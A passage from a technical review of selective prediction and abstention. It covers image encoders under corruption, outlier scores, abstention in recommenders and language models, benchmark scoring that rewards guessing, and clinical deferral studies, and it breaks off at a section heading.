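Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) report enough numbers in *Beyond Accuracy* for a rough correction. They tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on everyday photographs, and one was a baseline with random filters. For each of four classification datasets, they trained a linear classifier on the features of clean images. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels of severity.

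On clean images, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. This gain shrank towards zero as the corruption became more severe. It fell slightly below zero for the random-filter baseline under cloud and for three satellite encoders (OlmoEarth-Base, TerraMind and DOFA-Base) under sensor noise. In those cases, the rejected predictions were correct more often than the accepted ones.

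Part of the decline occurs because lower starting accuracy limits the possible gain. If every image in the rejected 10% were an error, accuracy would rise by a ninth of its starting value. That is 9.3 percentage points at the average clean accuracy of 84%, but only 1.7 points at 15%, the average accuracy under the heaviest cloud. Under the heaviest noise, average accuracy was 8%, so even an ideal ranking would have raised it by less than one point.

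The excess AURC shows the ranking more clearly. The last column gives the normalized AURC, which would be 100% for a random order. These percentages are approximate because they come from averages over all encoders and datasets.

| Test images | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.038 | 26% |
| Strongest motion blur | 47% | 0.148 | 42% |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 34% | 0.187 | 51% |
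| Cloud, grade 5 | 15% | 0.201 | 71% |

Excess AURC barely changed between the two cloud grades, but the ranking moved much closer to random. So the ranking failed, though it still contained some information even under the heaviest cloud.

The threshold also failed. Almost every encoder became overconfident, and the satellite encoders' expected calibration error reached 0.40 at cloud grade 3. Lehmann and colleagues tried three repairs that used no labelled cloudy images. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left the error at 0.40. Averaging five linear classifiers improved calibration somewhat at grade 3 but worsened it for one encoder at grade 5. A Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian alternative to the linear one, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the calibration error on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. These tests measured calibration, so they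 don't show whether any of the repairs improved the ranking.

Results on clean images were also a poor guide to choosing an encoder. The encoders' calibration errors on clean images and at cloud grade 3 had a rank correlation of only 0.07. For accuracy, the correlation was 0.39.

The satellite encoders made more confident errors than the encoders trained on everyday photographs. Averaged over the shifts, about 14% of test images for the satellite encoders, and 6% for the others, were misclassified with confidence above 0.9 and had features that the corruption had moved more than usual. As a group, the satellite encoders' features also kept more of their overall arrangement under corruption, which may be why confidence stayed high. This evidence is only correlational, and the two groups also differ in architecture and size. One satellite encoder, Panopticon, had equally stable features but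 made the fewest confident errors of all the encoders.

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) describes a failure that lies mostly in the rejection threshold. When Google's Gemini model received only a third of each video's frames, its confidence fell only modestly, so a threshold set on full videos would still accept nearly as many answers, based on much less evidence. Rejecting the less confident answers still reduced the error rate steadily, so the threshold could be reset using labelled examples with fewer frames.

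### Better outlier detection, worse selection

Inputs from outside the known classes also test the ranking. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it with nine sets of outliers, ranging from photographs of similar classes to medical images and random noise. They compared softmax confidence with the energy score, which is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the network's raw outputs.

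The next table shows what each score lets through at a threshold that accepts 95% of the correct predictions. The last two columns apply these rates to 1,000 ordinary images, of which the network misclassifies 190, plus 100 or 1,000 outliers.

| Score | Misclassified images accepted | Outliers accepted | Errors with 100 outliers | Errors with 1,000 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.1% | 43.3% | 142 | 532 |
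| Energy | 69.8% | 35.3% | 168 | 486 |
| SIRC | 54.0% | 30.1% | 133 | 403 |

Rejecting inputs by energy results in fewer errors than rejecting them by softmax confidence only if outliers make up more than about 30% of all inputs, because energy misses more of the network's mistakes on ordinary inputs.

The SIRC score of Xia and Bouganis (2022) was an early attempt to gain outlier detection without this loss. It starts with a softmax-based score and adds a second signal from the network's internal features. For softmax confidence, and with the researchers' standard settings, inputs are rejected in order of

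(1 − confidence) × (1 + exp(−3 − z))

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the feature signal lies above its average on ordinary data. At an average signal (z = 0), the second factor is 1.05 and hardly matters. At z = −5 it is 8.4, so an image with a confidence of 0.95 ranks alongside an ordinary image with a confidence of 0.60. One consequence of the formula is that the feature signal has no effect on an image with a confidence of exactly 1, however strange its features are.

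The version in the table uses entropy instead of softmax confidence. Its feature signal, the residual, measures how much of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training features. Entropy alone accepted 54.1% of the misclassified images and 38.2% of the outliers. Adding the residual cut the share of outliers accepted by eight percentage points without increasing the share of misclassified images accepted.

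SIRC also performed well when the feature signal was useless. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual alone accepted 99.6% of the outliers. SIRC accepted 18.1%, compared with 17.6% for entropy alone. ViM, an outlier detector that uses a weighted sum of the residual and energy, accepted 44.6%, compared with 14.2% for energy alone.

The more recent ShiftGuard study by Gogulapati also shows that a weighted sum can do harm. Among the 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images that each score ranked as most reliable, entropy left 8 errors, while a weighted sum of confidence, entropy and feature distance left 34. At 90% coverage the counts were nearly equal, at 281 and 286. Gogulapati suggests that confident predictions have nearly identical softmax scores, so a little noise from the distance can reorder them. SIRC limits this effect by giving the feature signal little influence unless it is unusually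 low.

Gogulapati did not test ShiftGuard on corrupted images, so the study does not show whether its certified error rates hold under distribution shift or whether feature distance would be more useful there.

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) argue that a selective predictor should be judged on its combined errors on ordinary inputs, inputs from unknown classes, and changed inputs from known classes. An outlier detector is a poor substitute for a selective predictor on changed inputs, because a photograph can look unfamiliar and still be easy to classify.

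They also identify a weakness of softmax scores, which depend on the overall scale of the network's raw outputs. In the earlier example of temperature scaling, dividing all the raw outputs by 3 reversed the order of two inputs. Liang and colleagues instead use scores based on margins between the raw outputs, the simplest being the difference between the two highest. This difference is 1 for the first input and 0.1 for the second, so their order stays the same at any temperature.

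In their experiments, the margin scores were more reliable than existing scores across various datasets and classifiers, including under moderate shifts. They compared the scores on the same trained classifiers, so the advantage comes from better ranking of inputs rather than more accurate classification. They leave open how to build the calibration sample used to set the threshold. Even if a score ranks shifted inputs well, a threshold set only on familiar data can accept too many of them.

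### Recommendations that go out of date

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) asks when rejecting more inputs stops helping a system that ranks films, products or patients. Raising a threshold from a to b removes the slice of inputs with confidence between a and b. Accuracy on the rest falls exactly when the removed inputs were more accurate than those that remain. The theorem is therefore that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no such slice is more accurate than the inputs above it. Images 6 and 7 in the opening example form a slice that breaks this condition.

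Doku's main test used 100,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. A model learned from the earlier ratings and predicted the later ones. Its confidence in a prediction was the number of ratings it had for the user or for the film, whichever was smaller. The table gives the root-mean-square error, in stars, after rejecting the least confident predictions according to this score and three others.

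| Share rejected | Number of ratings | Disagreement of five models | Recency of ratings | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 | 1.027 |
| 10% | 1.021 | 1.008 | 1.017 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.028 | 1.003 | 1.017 | 1.024 |
| 25% | 1.035 | 1.001 | 1.018 | 1.028 |

When the score was the number of ratings, abstention helped at rates up to 10% and did harm beyond that. A user with a long history may have changed taste, which the count doesn't reflect. Disagreement among five models worked much better, and so did a score based on how recently and how often the user had rated films and the film had been rated. Adding the counts to the recency score made it worse than random abstention, and one version had an error of 1.043 at a 25% abstention rate.

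Doku explains the results by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. "Structural" uncertainty comes from too little data, for example about a new user. "Contextual" uncertainty comes from missing information about the present situation, such as a change of taste. In this account, abstention works for structural uncertainty but becomes unreliable for contextual uncertainty. When the model had never seen the test users, rejecting predictions for films with few ratings steadily reduced the error from 1.057 to 1.012. For new films, the error fell only slightly, from 1.068 to 1.062.

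The evidence does not fully support this explanation. Doku calls it an empirical hypothesis and acknowledges that the evidence of failure under contextual uncertainty comes mainly from one MovieLens test. Even in that test, the result depended on the score used, since model disagreement gave a nearly steady improvement on the same ratings.

The medical test also leaves open whether the uncertainty was structural. On 10,000 hospital records, accuracy rose with every increase in the threshold, from 35% at full coverage to 99% at 0.9% coverage. Doku takes this steady rise as the main evidence that the uncertainty was structural, but that assumes the relationship the test was meant to check. In an early analysis of advertising data, the low-confidence group under a hand-made score had a conversion rate of 9.3%, higher than the 6.9% in the middle group. A model trained on the same features ordered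 the groups correctly, so the failure came from the score rather than the kind of uncertainty.

Doku also tried to repair the threshold by dividing the later ratings into four consecutive blocks of 5,000 and using each block's results to reset the thresholds for the next. After 15% of predictions were rejected, the average error was 1.032 with this updating and 1.028 without it. The difference came entirely from the first block, which had no earlier results from which to set thresholds. Over the other three, the averages were practically equal at 1.028 and 1.029. These results suggest that new thresholds made no difference, as one would expect when the order of the inputs is the problem.

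Another test used a classifier trained to recognise predictions with unusually large errors. Its AUROC fell from 0.71 on the training ratings to 0.62 on the later ones. Doku attributes the drop to the shift in the data, but the film model had been fitted to the training ratings, so its errors on them were smaller and perhaps of a different kind. A test on unseen ratings from the earlier period would show how much of the drop was due to time.

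### The missing comparison of total and epistemic uncertainty

None of these studies compares the total and epistemic uncertainty of the same model as rejection scores on shifted data. The closest is the MovieLens test, where disagreement among the five models is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But those models didn't estimate the noise in each rating. If we assume the noise is the same for every rating, total uncertainty is the disagreement plus a constant, and both scores reject the same predictions. The good result for disagreement therefore doesn't show that either score is better.

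*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested language models without a shift and found that total uncertainty gave a lower AURC than either component alone on every dataset, with reductions of over 20% on two of them. A shift could strengthen or weaken that result, because disagreement misses mistakes that the models share, but an overconfident estimate of the noise would harm the total score more than disagreement alone.

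The missing experiment would be easy to run for average loss, because corrupted image collections such as CIFAR-10C already have labels and any ensemble provides both scores. Researchers could report the error rate with the threshold set on clean images, then again with it reset on labelled corrupted images, to separate the threshold failure from the ranking failure. Regret would be harder to measure. Blurring a picture of a cat can make people less sure what it shows, so the human labels that Paplhám and colleagues used for clean images would not carry over to corrupted ones.

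## Abstention in language models

A classifier has one probability for each label, but a language model has one for each possible wording of its answer, and many wordings mean the same thing. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its answers to two questions:

| Question | Possible answers | Top wording | Top meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra" 0.35, "It's Canberra" 0.30, "The capital is Canberra" 0.25, "Sydney" 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
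| Year of a treaty | "1912" 0.60, "1913" 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A threshold on the probability of the top wording rejects the first question before the second, although the model is more likely to be right about the first. To apply Chow's rule, the system has to add up the probabilities of all wordings with the same meaning. The total uncertainty under zero-one loss is then 0.10 for the first question and 0.40 for the second.

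### Estimating confidence over meanings

A free-text answer can be worded in too many ways to list, so developers estimate the probabilities of meanings from a sample. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use a common method called semantic entropy. The language model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. A second, smaller model identifies answers that imply each other, and these form a group. The score is the entropy of the groups' shares of the ten answers. If seven answers mean "Canberra" and three mean "Sydney", the entropy is 0.61 nats.

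For zero-one loss, the matching score would be one minus the share of the largest group, here 0.3, because entropy can rank inputs differently when there are more than two meanings. Ten samples also give a coarse estimate. If a meaning has a probability of 0.9, all ten samples have that meaning about 35% of the time, and the estimated entropy is then zero, the same as if the probability were 1.

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so some systems use a probe, a small classifier that reads the language model's internal activations just before the model starts to answer. A correctness probe, trained on labelled examples, predicts whether the answer will be right. An entropy probe predicts whether the semantic entropy will be high. Training it requires sampled answers to the training questions but no answer key.

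Phillips and colleagues compared these scores on trivia (TriviaQA), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and medical exam questions without the answer options (MedicalQA). The table gives the AUROC, averaged over four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the wording | 0.646 | 0.662 | 0.622 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.760 | 0.702 |
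| Entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.610 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.721 | 0.659 |

Semantic entropy was the best single score on all three tasks, and the probability of the wording was the worst on two of them. On TriviaQA, the correctness probe performed almost as well as semantic entropy without any sampling.

A system can also ask the model how confident it is, or ask whether its proposed answer is true and use the probability it gives to "true". In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, the second method had an average AUROC of 0.486 over eight tasks for Mistral 7B, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.617 for the consistency of the model's sampled answers. Mistral 7B is a small model from 2024, and training can change how well a model reports its confidence.

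### A confidence target sets the reject cost

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that tests of language models state a confidence target t in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

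This is positive only when p is above t, so the model should answer above the target and abstain below it.

This is Chow's rule, expressed in points instead of losses. Subtracting each score from 1 and multiplying the result by 1 − t gives a loss of 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and 1 − t for abstaining. The reject cost c is therefore 1 − t, so Chow's threshold, 1 − c, is t.

With a target of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points and the reject cost is 0.25. If an answer has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would make answering worthwhile from a confidence of two thirds. Targets of 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to penalties of 1 and 9, respectively.

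Most tests don't penalize wrong answers, which corresponds to t = 0 and a reject cost of 1. Abstaining then scores the same as a wrong answer, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose two models correctly answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions. If one abstains on the remaining 400 and the other guesses and gets 40 of them right, the first scores 60% and the second 64%.

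| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 640 |
| 3 | 600 | −440 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing false statements. They argue that adding more tests of hallucination (plausible false statements) won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They propose instead adding confidence targets to established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench.

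When the question states the target, one model can do best at every target by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is too low for that target. When the target is hidden, a model that abstains more often does better only if the penalty for wrong answers is high.

The researchers trace the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't infer the ones it hasn't seen. The researchers prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, but it gains nothing by doing so on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers.

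The proof that guessing maximizes the score is simple and holds whatever the model believes. The claim that this is why hallucinations persist depends on how strongly developers optimize their models for such tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) provides more direct evidence from training, reporting that rewarding a model only for right answers often worsens its calibration and increases its errors on other kinds of questions.

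Their remedy is to have the model state a confidence q with each answer and to subtract the Brier penalty from its reward:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the reported confidence q equals p, where the reward is p² on average. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's probability as its confidence. This reward depends on confidence across the whole scale, whereas a test with a single target t checks only whether confidence is on the correct side of t. In the reported experiments, the reward improved both calibration and accuracy.

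### Comparing answers across models

Sampling one model repeatedly can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* therefore also compares its answers with those of other models. The method converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures the similarity of two answers by the angle between their lists. It then defines

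- aleatoric = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers
- epistemic = average similarity among its own answers − average similarity to the answers of a set of models
- total = aleatoric + epistemic = 1 − average similarity to the answers of the set

The method adds disagreement between models to the model's self-consistency, but self-consistency cancels out of the total. The score therefore depends only on how far the model's answers differ from those of the set of models.

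In a simple case, the method is an ordinary threshold on the expected loss of the answer, as in the earlier theory. Suppose similarity is 1 for answers with the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and two of five models always answer "Sydney" while the other three always answer "Canberra". For either model that answers "Sydney", the aleatoric score is 0 and the epistemic score is 0.6. The total of 0.6 is the expected zero-one loss of "Sydney" if all five models are equally plausible.

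The epistemic term differs from Bayesian epistemic uncertainty because the set consists of equally weighted, finished models from five companies, not a sample from a posterior. Unlike Bayesian epistemic uncertainty, the term can also be negative. If one model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40%, while the other four always answer "Canberra", the first model's similarity to itself is 0.52 and its similarity to the set is 0.58, so its epistemic score is −0.06.

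The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Granite 3.0 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. A larger Llama model judged whether the answers were right. Each score used ten answers per prompt: ten from the model itself for the aleatoric score, and two from each of the five models for the others. These are the AURCs, averaged over the five models:

| Task | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
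|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, partly ambiguous questions | 0.325 | 0.456 | 0.278 |
| CoQA, questions in a conversation | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 0.391 | 0.441 | 0.335 |
| HotpotQA, questions that combine several facts | 0.304 | 0.257 | 0.206 |
| NQ-open, questions from search users | 0.388 | 0.484 | 0.323 |
| QASPER, questions about scientific papers | 0.533 | 0.602 | 0.503 |
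| TriviaQA, trivia | 0.254 | 0.343 | 0.208 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.195 |
| WMT16, German–English translation | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.010 |
| XSum, summaries of news articles | 0.681 | 0.759 | 0.609 |

The total score had the lowest area on every task, between 6% and 63% below the better of its two parts. Results at a fixed coverage were less consistent. The total score gave the highest accuracy on eight tasks when the models answered 80% of the prompts, but at 90% coverage one of the parts was more accurate on five. Many of these differences are under one percentage point, which is only a few answers.

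Comparing models worked best on tasks where they tended to get the same questions right. On these tasks, models that answer correctly agree with each other, and models that answer incorrectly tend to make different mistakes. Comparing models is harder for summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can differ a lot. A strong model can also look wrong because weaker ones disagree with it. Llama solved 69% of the GSM8K problems, more than any other model, but its AUROC fell from 0.727 with the aleatoric score to 0.626 with the total score.

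The method raised the AUROC of two larger models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing models can't expose a false statement that they all learned from similar training data.

### Confident errors at strict risk limits

Errors that a model repeats in every sample are most harmful when the user wants a very low error rate. If all ten sampled answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether that meaning is right or wrong. Suppose 40% of questions have zero entropy and the model gets 12% of those wrong. No entropy threshold can then select a safer group, so the system can't get its selective risk below 12% without abstaining on everything.

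Phillips and colleagues found a cluster of confident errors for Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA. The correctness probe gave different scores to many of the questions that were tied on semantic entropy, with higher risk scores for many of the wrong answers. They therefore trained a second small classifier to combine semantic entropy with the probe's output. On TriviaQA, the combination raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.844 to 0.910 but lowered Llama 3.2 3B's from 0.884 to 0.863.

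They also tested whether the system stayed within a stated risk limit. For each limit from 5% to 30%, they chose the most lenient threshold that met it on a calibration sample, then measured the error rate on new questions. The table gives the average gap between the limit and this error rate.

| Model | TriviaQA, entropy | TriviaQA, entropy + probe | BioASQ, entropy | BioASQ, entropy + probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
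| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.041 | 0.049 | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.045 | 0.077 | 0.197 | 0.389 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.215 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.079 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.036 | 0.029 | 0.071 | 0.061 |

The probe reduced the gap for Gemma and Ministral but increased it for Llama and Qwen. On TriviaQA, the average gap across the four models fell from 0.084 to 0.053, entirely because of the large improvement for Gemma. The probe helped much more when the researchers added it to a weaker score, the probability of the wording, which reduced the average gap on TriviaQA from 0.189 to 0.062.

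In the paper's main example of a strict limit, Ministral on BioASQ, the system could not reach an error rate of 15% or less at any useful coverage with entropy-based scores alone. Adding the probe reduced the lowest error rate the system could reach and brought error rates closer to the strict limits. On MedicalQA, where the models answered only 17% to 23% of the questions correctly, no method came close to meeting the limits reliably.

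Qwen's gap of 0.389 on BioASQ may partly reflect excessive caution. When a system abstains on every question, the measure uses the model's error rate without abstention, which is about 60% here. Complete abstention at every limit would therefore give a gap of about 0.42. Sampling error also matters, because each calibration sample had only 150 questions and the method did not correct for it. Even 50 error-free calibration answers would guarantee only an error rate below 4.5% at δ = 0.1, for a single threshold chosen in advance.

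### Removing frames from a video

*Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested how removing evidence affects the confidence of Gemini 2.0 Flash, using 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos from the NExT-QA dataset. The model received up to 18 frames per video, then only 6. Its average stated confidence fell from 0.832 to 0.804. A second measure, the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rose slightly from 0.870 to 0.876.

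The paper takes this as evidence that the model doesn't know when it lacks information, but confidence should follow the chance of being right, and six frames were usually enough to answer correctly. With the prompt that asked for a stated confidence, the error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%. At a threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7% and selective risk stayed at about 9%, so a user who kept the old threshold would still get the error rate they expected.

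Frames from only one half of the video were a harder test. The table uses the probability of the chosen option as the confidence.

| Frames | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18, whole video | 82.4% | 0.871 | 0.047 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 0.063 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 0.088 |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 0.085 |

Accuracy fell by about four to five points when the model was given only half of the video, but its confidence hardly changed. This is better evidence of a threshold failure, although the sample is small and the study covers one older model.

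The paper proposes limiting confidence to what the available evidence can support. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) try something similar for scientific claims. Their system splits a claim into conditions, and a separate model scores how strongly the evidence supports or contradicts each one. They report that abstaining at low confidence greatly reduced errors at moderate coverage. However, the system takes its overall confidence from the most clearly settled essential condition. On biomedical questions, it can therefore answer "yes" with high confidence when the evidence supports one essential condition but does not address another.

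### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience that does penalize errors. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, which is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5. The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly:

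wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% at high effort on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version of the test introduced in October 2026, which means it almost always abstained or gave a partial answer when it did not get a question right. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions answered correctly, but that share doesn't show how often a model answers incorrectly instead of abstaining.

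This rate can change quickly within a model family. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those figures come from the previous version of the test, which had different questions, so they can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Argon's 4%.

The hallucination rate measures how readily a model abstains, but provides little information about whether it abstains on the right questions. Suppose a model would get 70 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. The table compares abstaining at random with abstaining using a perfect ranking.

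| Rule | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 10 questions at random | 7 | 3 | 90 | 3% | 4 |
| Answer the first 80 in a perfect ranking | 70 | 10 | 20 | 33% | 60 |

The random rule has a much lower hallucination rate because it rarely answers, although its choice of which questions to answer is useless. On the real test, LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and answered 79% of the questions correctly. This implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

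The net score combines knowledge, ranking and the choice of threshold, so it doesn't isolate ranking either. Measuring ranking would require a confidence score for every question. Testers could also ask the same questions at several stated targets t to get several points on each model's risk-coverage curve.

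## Studies of systems that hand cases to people

When a model defers a patient's scan to a human reader, the reader's mistakes also count toward the system's errors, and the reader may behave differently after learning that the model abstained.

### Learning from past cases which scores to hand over

CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) adds a deferral rule to an existing diagnostic model without changing the model. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) fit the rule to the model's scores, clinicians' opinions and true diagnoses from past cases.

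The rule maximizes λ times the sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) plus 1 − λ times the specificity (the share of healthy people cleared). Suppose the model would call a scan with score z healthy. Deferring helps if the patient is sick and the clinician notices, and does harm if the patient is healthy and the clinician raises a false alarm. The system should therefore defer when

λ × f(z | sick) × (clinician's detection rate at z) > (1 − λ) × f(z | healthy) × (clinician's false alarm rate at z)

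where f is the density of the score in each group. A similar comparison applies when the model would raise the alarm. This is the earlier rule for deferring to an expert, with the model's score as the only information about the case.

Cancers are rare in screening, so many thresholds often fit a small dataset equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimated densities, which usually yields a single range of scores to defer. Smoothing worked better than a direct search for thresholds on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning. On larger datasets, the two approaches gave nearly identical results.

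The main test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In Britain, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

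CoDoC cut the number of reads by two thirds, and recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The paper's abstract gives a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. For three models, it raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, with a human reading one of every three or four cases. It did not improve the two most accurate models. To check whether the rule was too simple, the researchers allowed up to ten separate deferral ranges and fitted them to the test data. Even this barely helped, so those models' scores contained almost no information about which X-rays the radiologists would read better.

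A deferral rule can use more information than a single score. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added uncertainty estimates to a learned deferral method. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), this reduced the share of patients deferred from 69% to 36% with the same F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

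Accuracy may depend on whether the model or the physician reads first. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (2023) simulated several arrangements for finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model read first and deferred if uncertain, and 82.4% when the physician read first and deferred to the model. The model alone reached 84.7% and physicians alone 80.8%.

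In *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe their work on CoDoC as theoretical because it used historic data and did not take place in clinics. Such a simulation combines the model's answers with clinicians' past opinions and assumes that the clinicians would have given the same opinions on deferred cases.

### How people respond to an abstention

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption with 198 online participants. Each participant looked at 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, all deferred by a model, and decided whether each contained an animal. The researchers varied whether participants were told the model had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. They chose photographs on which the model was right exactly half the time.

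| | Not told of the deferral | Told of the deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction hidden | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| Prediction shown | about 56% | about 59% |

The two approximate accuracies follow from the published averages. Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when told of a deferral, but they did not measure effort.

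The predictions did harm because photographs that were difficult for the model tended to be difficult for people too. Without help, participants agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it classified correctly, so a correct prediction could change few of their answers, whereas a wrong one could mislead them more often. Showing participants only the prediction raised their accuracy by 5.1 percentage points where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where it was wrong.

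A later experiment had a less favourable result. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to treat simulated patients with acute respiratory failure, based on real cases. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a combination of these, or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI, then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all the model's predictions or only some, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the others.

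Because the researchers knew the diagnoses, they could withhold every wrong prediction. They also withheld a few correct ones to imitate an imperfect rule. The table covers only the treatment decisions for which the rule would withhold the prediction.

| | Accuracy | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

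Withholding the predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its original level, but clinicians still left more sick patients untreated than they had without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had confirmed in advance that it wasn't one. False negatives rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and 2 points among those who had, but the experienced group also differed in age, sex and profession.

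Everyone treated the patients without AI first, which weakens the comparison with no AI. Fatigue or the mere introduction of a tool could have contributed to the rise in false negatives, which was about the same in both AI groups. The comparison between those two groups is randomized and shows a clear difference in false positives.

The clinicians' error rate was 38% without AI and 45% when the model deferred, although this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a deferral threshold based on past readings would use the 38% figure and hand over too many cases.

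### A randomized trial of how many radiologists read a scan

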